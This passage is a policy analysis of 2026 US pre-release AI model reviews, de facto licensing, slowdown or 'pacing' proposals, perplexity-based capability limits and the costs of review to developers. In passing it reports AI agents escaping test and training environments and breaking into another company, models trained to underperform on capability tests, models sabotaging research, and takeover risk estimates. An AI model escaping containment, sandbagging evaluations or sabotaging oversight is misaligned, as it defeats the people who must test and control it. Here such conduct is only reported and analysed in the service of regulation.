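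CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the administration had approved a broad launch. The launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied that the government had given permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

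This delay went beyond anything in the executive order. The framework did not yet exist, and the order's only window comes before a preview with partners, whereas here officials influenced when the preview ended and the public got the model. They also seem to have kept a say over who could join such previews. On 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners, which the companies had previously chosen themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House again called participation voluntary.

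### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

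Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would cover top models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). This leaves out the releases that no government can reverse. Open models were still less capable than the best American ones in August, so the exemption may have done little harm at first. The potential harm would grow as they caught up, and an open model that reached the level of Mythos could be released online without any official having seen it.

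In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called on the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the text. Smaller companies had to guess at rules that their large rivals had read. On 3 September Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. It was still secret a week later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

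The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, listed what the public did not know about it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### GPT-6 Astra and the September accord

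The next big test of the system was GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI itself slowed the model. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and would expand its testing before any release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached this level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, which it now judged sufficient.

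The government also reviewed Astra before release. Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that officials had not asked for any changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers within days. Only a small group of testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. The launch looks much like the staged launch of GPT-5.6, except that OpenAI presented the restrictions as its own safety measures and nobody reported that the government had requested them.

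On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The government has no role in any layer, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

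The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord's text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. The accord did not replace the August framework, so from October the administration had a public policy of self-regulation alongside a secret process for reviewing models.

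### Licensing in practice?

The American practice does not meet the last of the three conditions for pre-release authorisation, because neither the order nor the accord makes it illegal to release a model while officials are still testing it or after they have objected. The dispute is over whether developers have to wait in practice. If they do, the result is de facto licensing, in which companies wait for government consent although no law requires it.

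Conner's August article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, made the fullest case that this had happened. Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Every developer saw from the export controls what the government could do to a company's most valuable product. When officials approached OpenAI two weeks later, refusing would have been obviously risky, whatever the executive order said about voluntary participation. Conner adds that OpenAI had already seen the administration punish Anthropic in the dispute over military contracts.

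Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, but objects to power without rules. In one hypothetical example, an administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, denies it to the Democrats and never tells anyone. In another, it delays one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Conner wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override to guard against such abuses.

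Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, had already reached a similar conclusion when Trump signed the order, arguing that its voluntary testing programme was really a system of involuntary preapproval. On 26 June, with Fable 5 offline and GPT-5.6 restricted, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. Ball and Conner come from opposite political camps, so partisanship alone can't explain why they agree.

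The text of the order and some of the autumn's events support the White House's position. The Next Web argued that officials could not have withheld approval of Astra because they had no approval to give, and that OpenAI was bound by its own classification. OpenAI's policy held Astra back in August. The accord also suggests that the government did not want licensing, since a government that wanted to approve every frontier model would have had little reason to celebrate companies for policing themselves.

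*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. The decision worried British officials. Anthropic could refuse because its participation was voluntary. By contrast, in the American episodes of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic refused a comparable request from Washington.

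The evidence of de facto licensing is strongest for the two weeks around the start of July. OpenAI had a model ready to launch and did not want a restricted preview, yet it accepted one and waited until CAISI had finished testing. If the unnamed sources are right about Lutnick's call, this was very close to an order. Even without the call, the fate of Fable 5 very likely played some part in OpenAI's decision. Astra is poor evidence either way. Officials asked for no changes, so nobody found out whether OpenAI would have launched over their objections, or how they would have responded. The practice could have lapsed by September, or become so routine that it no longer caused visible conflict.

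### Unknown criteria

Critics on both sides of the licensing dispute complain that developers cannot find out what the government wants. Ball wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He thought even administration officials did not know what safeguards would make them comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approval in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts they now needed.

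Those remarks date from June, before the framework existed, and OpenAI made a milder version of the same point at the time. The framework may have answered some of these questions for the companies that have read it, but they remain open for everyone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published on 9 October, notes that the order itself contains no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A regional bank that wants early access to a model to repair its own software therefore can't tell whether it qualifies. The NSA director also sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake.

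It is reasonable for the government to keep the questions in its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn what American officials worry about most. Those reasons don't justify secrecy about the deadlines, the choice of partners or the grounds on which officials might object to a release. The FDA, for example, keeps companies' trade secrets and still tells them what kind of trials it expects.

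The Fable 5 episode exposed a problem that publishing the framework might not solve. Anthropic noted that the industry had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so governments had no agreed point at which to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale based on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own account of the Amazon report, the technique would have scored very low on the first measure, since much weaker models could do the same work. With a shared scale, the June shutdown might have been prevented, or the government might at least have had to explain why it disagreed.

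The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently of both the developers and the NSA. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would fit within the existing order, but developers still would not know how safe a covered model has to be before its general release, because the order sets no such standard.

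## How a slowdown mandate differs

In 2026 the US government intervened only over who could use a finished model. OpenAI could keep training its next model while it waited to launch GPT-5.6 widely. A slowdown mandate would also cover that training, because it limits the growth of capabilities inside companies, even those that never release their best models.

### Forms of slowdown

The simplest slowdown mandate is a pause, in which developers stop improving frontier models for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. They may still sell their existing models.

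A cap on training compute limits how many operations a developer may use to train a model. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations only determines which models the bill covers, whereas a cap at that number would forbid larger training runs. A cap is fairly easy to check, but researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so the government would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks such gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

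A limit on capability forbids models above a certain score or with certain abilities, however much computing they took. The broadest example is an open letter from October 2025, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The letter's signers wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. A developer can't measure a model's abilities until it has trained the model, so a capability limit has to rely on forecasts or require companies to lock away any model that turns out too strong.

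The last form limits the use of AI to do AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, the company's model, led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If each model helps build a better one, progress could become too fast for people to oversee. A law could bar the newest models from this work without restricting human researchers.

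Supporters often prefer the word "pacing", which can mean any of these. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models, but that pacing does not mean halting training. Other writers count a complete halt as pacing. It is therefore hard to tell what a politician who supports "pacing" is backing until there is a specific rule.

### Four options for the United States

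The most detailed set of rules is in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The paper proposes four options, roughly in order of difficulty, and recommends choosing only one of the middle two.

The first option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. One way to enforce it is to require developers to use all their computing for inference (running existing models) for outside customers. Training and AI-run experiments inside the company would then be illegal. A company could still generate training data in advance, and its engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government sets up something better.

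The second option divides a company's computing. At least 70% might go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A company might cheat by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models, which would look like ordinary customer use. To prevent this, the group would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

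Safety research is harder to define, because most experiments that make a model safer also teach the company something about making it more capable. The group proposes requiring companies to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor. However, researchers might avoid experiments on the company's production systems for fear of giving away secrets, which could make the safety work less useful. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

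The third option restricts which models may help with AI research. The group's best guess is that a model should have finished training at least nine months before it is used this way. Developers could still train and sell stronger models. If the public got each model two months after training, customers would have it for seven months before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. The delay would also give the company time to discover whether a model was trying to sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

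The fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the risk of letting each company continue, and the government would set the maximum allowed. A company could exceed that limit by using an untrustworthy model internally, even if it trained no new models, or stay below it by choosing a safer but less efficient design.

The group's example of a maximum is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. It assumes that there are three frontier companies and that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These figures are illustrative, and the group concedes that the limit is enormously high. By comparison,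 the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

The group considers a well-run risk limit the best of the four, but also the easiest for a hostile government to abuse. A rule on computing applies equally to every company, whereas an assessor's judgement can be biased against one company without anyone being able to prove it. Officials who decide on releases could abuse their judgement in the same way.

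The group's members disagree about whether to slow development sharply now. They all support a sharp slowdown around the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

### What AI company staff asked for

The proposals responded to "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. By the next day, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both their companies endorsed the statement. A week before it was published, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face.

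In the statement, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers ask only for Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to pace automated AI development. They don't ask any company to slow down now, or propose a speed, a threshold at which to act, or a law. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers. He reported that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, with someone outside the industry to check that every company complied.

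The signers made the same request but held quite different opinions. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that survival required coordination to slow down. Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Another OpenAI signer opposed stopping at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the text understated the danger. The statement is good evidence that many people in the industry want governments to be able to slow AI, but it can't show how many would vote for a mandate today.

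In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) is more specific than before, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, which might let officials act before a superintelligence exists. The magazine Reason objected in the headline of a November article that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The same article reported that Casar's priority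 for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would leave companies free to release models and to improve them by human effort.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is based on the idea of a kill switch, a means of shutting down a system that already exists. A shutdown can end an emergency, but it may not delay the next model. The power to shut down a model would slow development only if officials could also use it to halt training, and for long enough to delay new models. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could suspend development, but only for 90 days at a time.

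### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November, also proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

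They suggest measuring perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. When a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. The more probability it gives to the fragments that actually follow, the lower its perplexity. A perplexity of two means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, and the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

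The proposal lacks most of what a mandate would need. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary that shares the essay's title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment. But OpenAI made that decision itself and could decide when to resume.

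Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. A regulator enforcing a capability limit could use such forecasts to act before the developer had finished the model. But Kaplan argued that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If governments limited loss alone, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The two companies' figures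 are also hard to compare, because each tests its models on its own code.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would leave untouched. Ivanov estimated how scores on a general capability index rose with release date, at constant perplexity, across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the rate for the best open models. If the result holds for the leading companies' closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it holds for them, especially if a cap led companies to concentrate on the later stages of training. Companies could also make a model's perplexity look worse on purpose. For example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but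 can otherwise be as capable as any.

Even so, halving the speed of progress would be a large effect. A simple model shows how it compares with a delay before release.

### A delay compared with slower growth

Let C(t) be the capability of the best model inside any company at time t, and P(t) the capability of the best model available to the public. If the public gets each model a time d after the company has it, then

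P(t) = C(t − d)

Authorisation makes d longer and leaves C alone. A slowdown makes C grow more slowly, and P then grows more slowly too.

The research group Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that this rate continues and that the public normally gets a model 60 days after its developer does. The table compares a 30-day government review, added to those 60 days, with a slowdown that halves growth. Scores are given as points above the best internal model on the day the policy begins.

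| Policy | Best internal model after 1 year | Best public model after 1 year | Best internal model after 2 years | Best public model after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.0 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 25.7 |
| 30-day review | 14.0 | 10.5 | 28.0 | 24.5 |
| Growth halved | 7.0 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 12.8 |

The 30-day review leaves the public about 1.2 points behind where it would otherwise have been (14 × 30/365). This gap is the same after two years as after one, because the developer trains the next model while officials review the last. Halving growth leaves the internal frontier 7 points lower after one year and 14 after two. To hold the public back that much, a review would have to last about five months in the first year and eleven in the second, and it still would not affect the models inside companies.

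The two policies also have opposite effects on the gap between companies and everyone else. After a year, the gap is 2.3 points with neither policy. The review widens it to 3.5 because companies move ahead while the public waits, whereas halving growth narrows it to 1.2. This is an argument for a slowdown if the main worry is AI companies having abilities that outsiders can't see or match.

The comparison doesn't depend much on the exact trend. Ivanov gives Epoch's figure as 16.6 points a year, which would raise the public's lag from the review to 1.4 points and the effect of halved growth to 8.3 points in the first year. If AI research speeds up, though, a fixed delay leaves the public further behind. At 28 points a year, the lag from a 30-day review would be 2.3 points. The public's 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 amounts to half a point at the old rate.

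A review can be useful even if it has little effect on the index, which measures general ability. A month may be enough for software makers to repair the flaws that a new AI model can find. Officials may also discover that the AI model's safeguards don't work, or refuse to clear it. The mathematical model leaves out these possibilities. It also treats progress as a straight line, although companies release AI models in jumps.

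### What inspectors would have to check

A release is hard to hide because a developer has to tell customers about a product to sell it. The authority would need to confirm that the model on sale is the one it tested and that a preview has no more users than the authority approved, but judging the test results would be harder.

A slowdown mandate requires inspectors to know at all times what a company is doing with its computers. A complete pause is the easiest form to check, because any training run breaks a rule that all computing must serve outside customers. If the rule were that at least 70% of computing must serve them, inspectors would have to measure the share and check that the customers were real. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were very harsh, but would prefer auditors who work inside the company.

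Enforcing a limit on capability requires access to unreleased models. A company might also train a model to do badly on capability tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI to search the company's work for signs of cheating. An authority reviewing releases would face the same problem, but only with models the company wanted to sell.

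Whether a limit on AI research applies depends on what people are using a model for. If an engineer asked Claude to speed up software that both answers customers' questions and generates training data, an inspector would have to decide whether that was AI research, and there might be thousands of such cases a day. Anthropic has begun to publish measurements that would help, covering how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing. But its estimate that Claude led 26% of research relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A regulator would have to check those ratings independently before using them to enforce a legal limit.

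Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic has committed to this and begun working with such evaluators. They could also improve an authorisation system by telling officials about problems during training that a company's application might leave out. A government that began with authorisation could therefore build some of the expertise a slowdown would need, if it put inspectors inside companies rather than relying only on tests of finished models. Checking other countries' compliance would be much harder.

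### Where the two policies overlap

In the model, authorisation affects only the delay d, unless that delay has no end. If an authority refuses every model above a certain level, the public frontier stays where it is and d grows by a day every day. If it instead lets d grow by half a day every day, public progress halves. In both cases developers could legally keep improving their internal models, but they would have less reason to spend billions of dollars on models they might never be able to sell.

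Shorter delays could have a similar but smaller effect, because they postpone the revenue that pays for training. A law described as a review could also require a company to wait for a decision on one model before training the next. If a developer normally produces a model every 60 days, a 30-day wait each time would stretch the cycle to 90 days and cut growth by a third, from 14 points a year to about 9.

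Some slowdowns would hardly restrict releases. Under the AI Futures Project's second option, companies would have to use most of their computing power to serve customers, so existing models might become cheaper and easier to get. A company could also release each new model as soon as it was ready. However, the group lists public releases among the things a pacing policy could restrict, so it does not treat release authorisation and slowdowns as entirely separate.

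Altman and Brockman's proposal combines elements of a slowdown mandate and authorisation. Each limit would hold capabilities down, as a slowdown does, but a company could pass it by showing that its safeguards were good enough, as it would to get a model authorised. If a government made the limits binding and judged the safeguards itself, it would be authorising development instead of release. The rule might delay companies by only a few weeks at each limit if they always had the evidence ready, but if nobody could produce it, the result would be a pause.

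## What authorisation costs a developer

The claim that authorisation burdens developers less than a slowdown holds only if waiting does them little harm. A review of a few weeks that applies to every competitor probably does little harm, at least compared with halving the growth of capabilities. But besides losing sales, a developer has to prepare evidence, show officials things it would rather keep secret, and wait longer to learn from ordinary users. It also has to plan around a launch date that it doesn't control, and officials may refuse the model.

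### The price of waiting

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days and sells each one until the next replaces it. Without a review, it launches models on days 0, 60 and 120. With a 30-day review, it launches them on days 30, 90 and 150, if it keeps training during the review. Each model still has 60 days on the market. The company first has to sell its old model for an extra month, and from then on its best product is always 30 days behind what it could have offered.

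It is hard to know what customers would pay for a month's progress, but Anthropic's growth suggests an upper limit. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. That is about 13% every 30 days. If newer models caused all of this growth, a company permanently 30 days behind would earn about 11% less than it otherwise would. But much of the growth probably came from customers who were just starting to use AI and would have managed with the previous month's model.

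The table therefore assumes that revenue falls by 3% for each 30 days of delay if all competitors wait equally long, and by 10% if a strong competitor doesn't have to wait. Both percentages are illustrative guesses. The dollar figures apply them to a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

| Delay | Revenue lost if every competitor waits | Revenue lost if a strong competitor does not wait |
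|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4% ($0.2 billion a quarter) | 4.8% ($0.8 billion a quarter) |
| 30 days | 3% ($0.5 billion a quarter) | 10% ($1.7 billion a quarter) |
| 90 days | 8.7% ($1.5 billion a quarter) | 27% ($4.6 billion a quarter) |
| One year | 31% ($5.2 billion a quarter) | 72% ($12.1 billion a quarter) |

On the same assumptions, a slowdown that halved progress at every company would put each one six months behind after a year and cost it 17% of revenue. After two years, each would be a year behind and would lose 31%, although it would also save money on training. A 30-day review would still cost 3%. The premise therefore holds for short reviews, but a year-long review would cost a developer as much from the start as halved progress would after two years.

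Interest on the money already spent matters much less. If a model cost $1 billion to train and the company borrows at 10% a year, a 30-day wait costs about $8 million.

How much business a developer loses to competitors while it waits for authorisation depends on whether they have to wait too. If a rule covers all developers, none of them loses customers to a competitor because of it, so each company loses less under a binding rule than by holding back alone. The rule can also cover foreign companies. Sexton's proposal would apply to any developer that releases a frontier model in the United States, so a foreign rival would gain a head start only in other countries or by releasing open weights.

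A delay also costs a developer more if its model's lead is ended by something other than its own next model. Suppose a rival outside the regime will release something better 60 days after a developer finishes its model. A 14-day review takes nearly a quarter of the developer's time in the lead, a 30-day review half, and a 90-day review all of it. Commercial lives this short are realistic. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale on 9 July and began releasing its successor, GPT-6 Astra, eight weeks later.

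Unpredictable reviews can do more damage than long ones. If the developer with a new model every 60 days still faces reviews averaging 30 days, but they alternate between 10 and 50, it launches its first model on day 10, its second on day 110 and its third on day 130. The second model, which may have cost as much as the others, is on sale for only 20 days before the third launches. If a competitor gets a short review when this developer gets a long one, the developer falls 40 days behind, even though the same law applies to both. A fixed 30-day wait would have avoided both problems.

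Part of a government review could take place without delaying the launch, because developers already spend weeks testing a finished model and officials could test it at the same time. If 20 days of a 30-day review overlapped with the company's own tests, the review would delay the launch by only ten days. But the company may change the model after officials have started testing, and officials would then need to repeat some tests on the final version.

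### Evidence, secrets and the risk of refusal

Computing is a small part of the cost of preparing evidence. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes automated attacks on the model's safeguards that used more than 700,000 A100 chip-hours, or about $1 million of computing at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. Skilled staff are scarcer than computing. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

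No law required either effort, so authorisation adds only the cost of what officials want that the company would not have done anyway. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised the government dedicated teams for joint research and "a significant compute allocation". If an authority asked every developer for that much, the cost would be real, though modest for companies of this size.

The harm to a developer from disclosing secrets is harder to estimate. Officials can test a hosted model by sending it requests, without seeing its weights or how the company trained it. But to judge the safeguards, they may need to know how the filters work, and that knowledge would help an attacker or a competitor. An official who learns it may later work for a rival company. The government can also be a developer's customer or its opponent in court, as it is for Anthropic. A law could reduce these risks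 by keeping weights on the developer's own computers, limiting what reviewers may copy, and forbidding other agencies to use test results in contract disputes. It could not remove the risks if the authority needed to investigate how a model was trained.

A developer waiting for authorisation loses user feedback, and this loss is easy to overlook. OpenAI wanted to learn from its GPT-5.6 preview whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. About 20 organisations can reveal some of these problems, but millions of users would find many more, and sooner. An authority could allow a limited preview during its review, with participants varied enough to give useful feedback. The wait also lets the developer repair faults before they annoy or harm paying customers.

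A refusal could cost a developer far more than a delay. Suppose officials refuse one model in 20, and each refusal delays release by another 90 days while the developer improves its safeguards. That adds an average of only 4.5 days per model, but a developer that is refused waits the full 90. If refusals are permanent and each model costs $1 billion to train, the expected loss is $50 million per model. These numbers are illustrative, and real refusals would probably fall mostly on the strongest models, which developers most want to sell.

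Conditional approval would make outright refusals rarer, but the conditions can make the product worse. For example, the filter that got Fable 5 back on sale sometimes blocks harmless coding requests. Those requests go to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so programmers don't always get the model they paid for.

### What GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 cost their makers

OpenAI waited 11 days for the government's approval of GPT-5.6, which a source confirmed to Axios, and launched the model two days later. In its announcement of the preview, OpenAI complained that such a process kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, but did not estimate the cost of the delay.

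The delay probably cost less than the second column of the table suggests. OpenAI could still sell GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market too for the first five of the 13 days. The restriction came as a surprise, so it was harder to plan for than a statutory review of the same length. For example, OpenAI had announced plans to offer the model in July on very fast Cerebras chips. A company that reserves hardware for a launch may have to pay for it even if the launch is delayed.

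Anthropic's loss was different because customers already had Fable 5, and some may have built products on it, when the government forced it off the market for 19 days. The company's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. If Fable 5 would have added 5% to that, an illustrative figure, the suspension cost about $120 million in lost revenue. The true figure may be lower, because subscribers were due to get the model at no extra charge until 22 June, more than halfway through the suspension.

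Anthropic has since had to describe these events in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it first sells shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a warning that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the president's February order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models could cause "material revenue losses". The prospectus separately lists the Fable 5 suspension as something that could happen again and harm the company's reputation. The report quotes no dollar figure for any of these events.

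The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to estimate the suspension's effect on Anthropic in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by comparing its forecasts from before the suspension with new ones made on 18 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Its central forecast of Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion a year. Claude Code, the company's fastest-growing product, ran on older models that the order did not cover. But the pessimistic forecasts worsened. Before the suspension, FutureSearch gave Anthropic a one-in-ten chance of being worth less than $750 billion 90 days after its shares began trading. The suspension lowered that threshold to $627 billion, and it recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central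 forecast, so the suspension did not delay the sale for long.

These judgements come from one forecaster and rely on assumptions about how investors think, but they fit the idea that uncertainty cost Anthropic more than the 19 days of lost sales did. Investors had learned that the government could switch off the company's best product at short notice. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) during the suspension. Customers can react the same way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A business that depended on Fable 5 would have similar reasons for caution.

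Falling behind a competitor may be even worse. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. Fable 5 was back on sale for that whole quarter. Other causes may have contributed, including Anthropic's terms for retaining Fable users' data, so we can't use the episode to estimate what each day behind a rival costs. But it is a reason to take the losses in the table's second column seriously.

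### Whether the government could review models in weeks

The cost estimates for short reviews are irrelevant if reviews take years. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, predicts long delays based on other federal systems. It points out that the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, whereas AI companies often measure development in months. If AI reviews took that long, authorisation would in effect be a ban, because every model would be out of date by the time it was legal to sell.

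The comparison overstates the likely wait. Those five to nine years begin before the aircraft is ready, and the manufacturer spends much of them finishing the design and flying test aircraft. AI testing has also been much faster so far. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz judged in the spring that CAISI's tests had not appreciably slowed releases.

Still, those tests had no consequences. Once a bad result can keep a product off the market, the company has reason to dispute it and officials have reason to ask for more tests. Sexton, who supports mandatory review, concedes that the FDA can take years to act, and even decades if the rules are too strict. A law could guard against such delays with a firm deadline, a short list of dangers to test for, and an agreed range of updates that need no new review.

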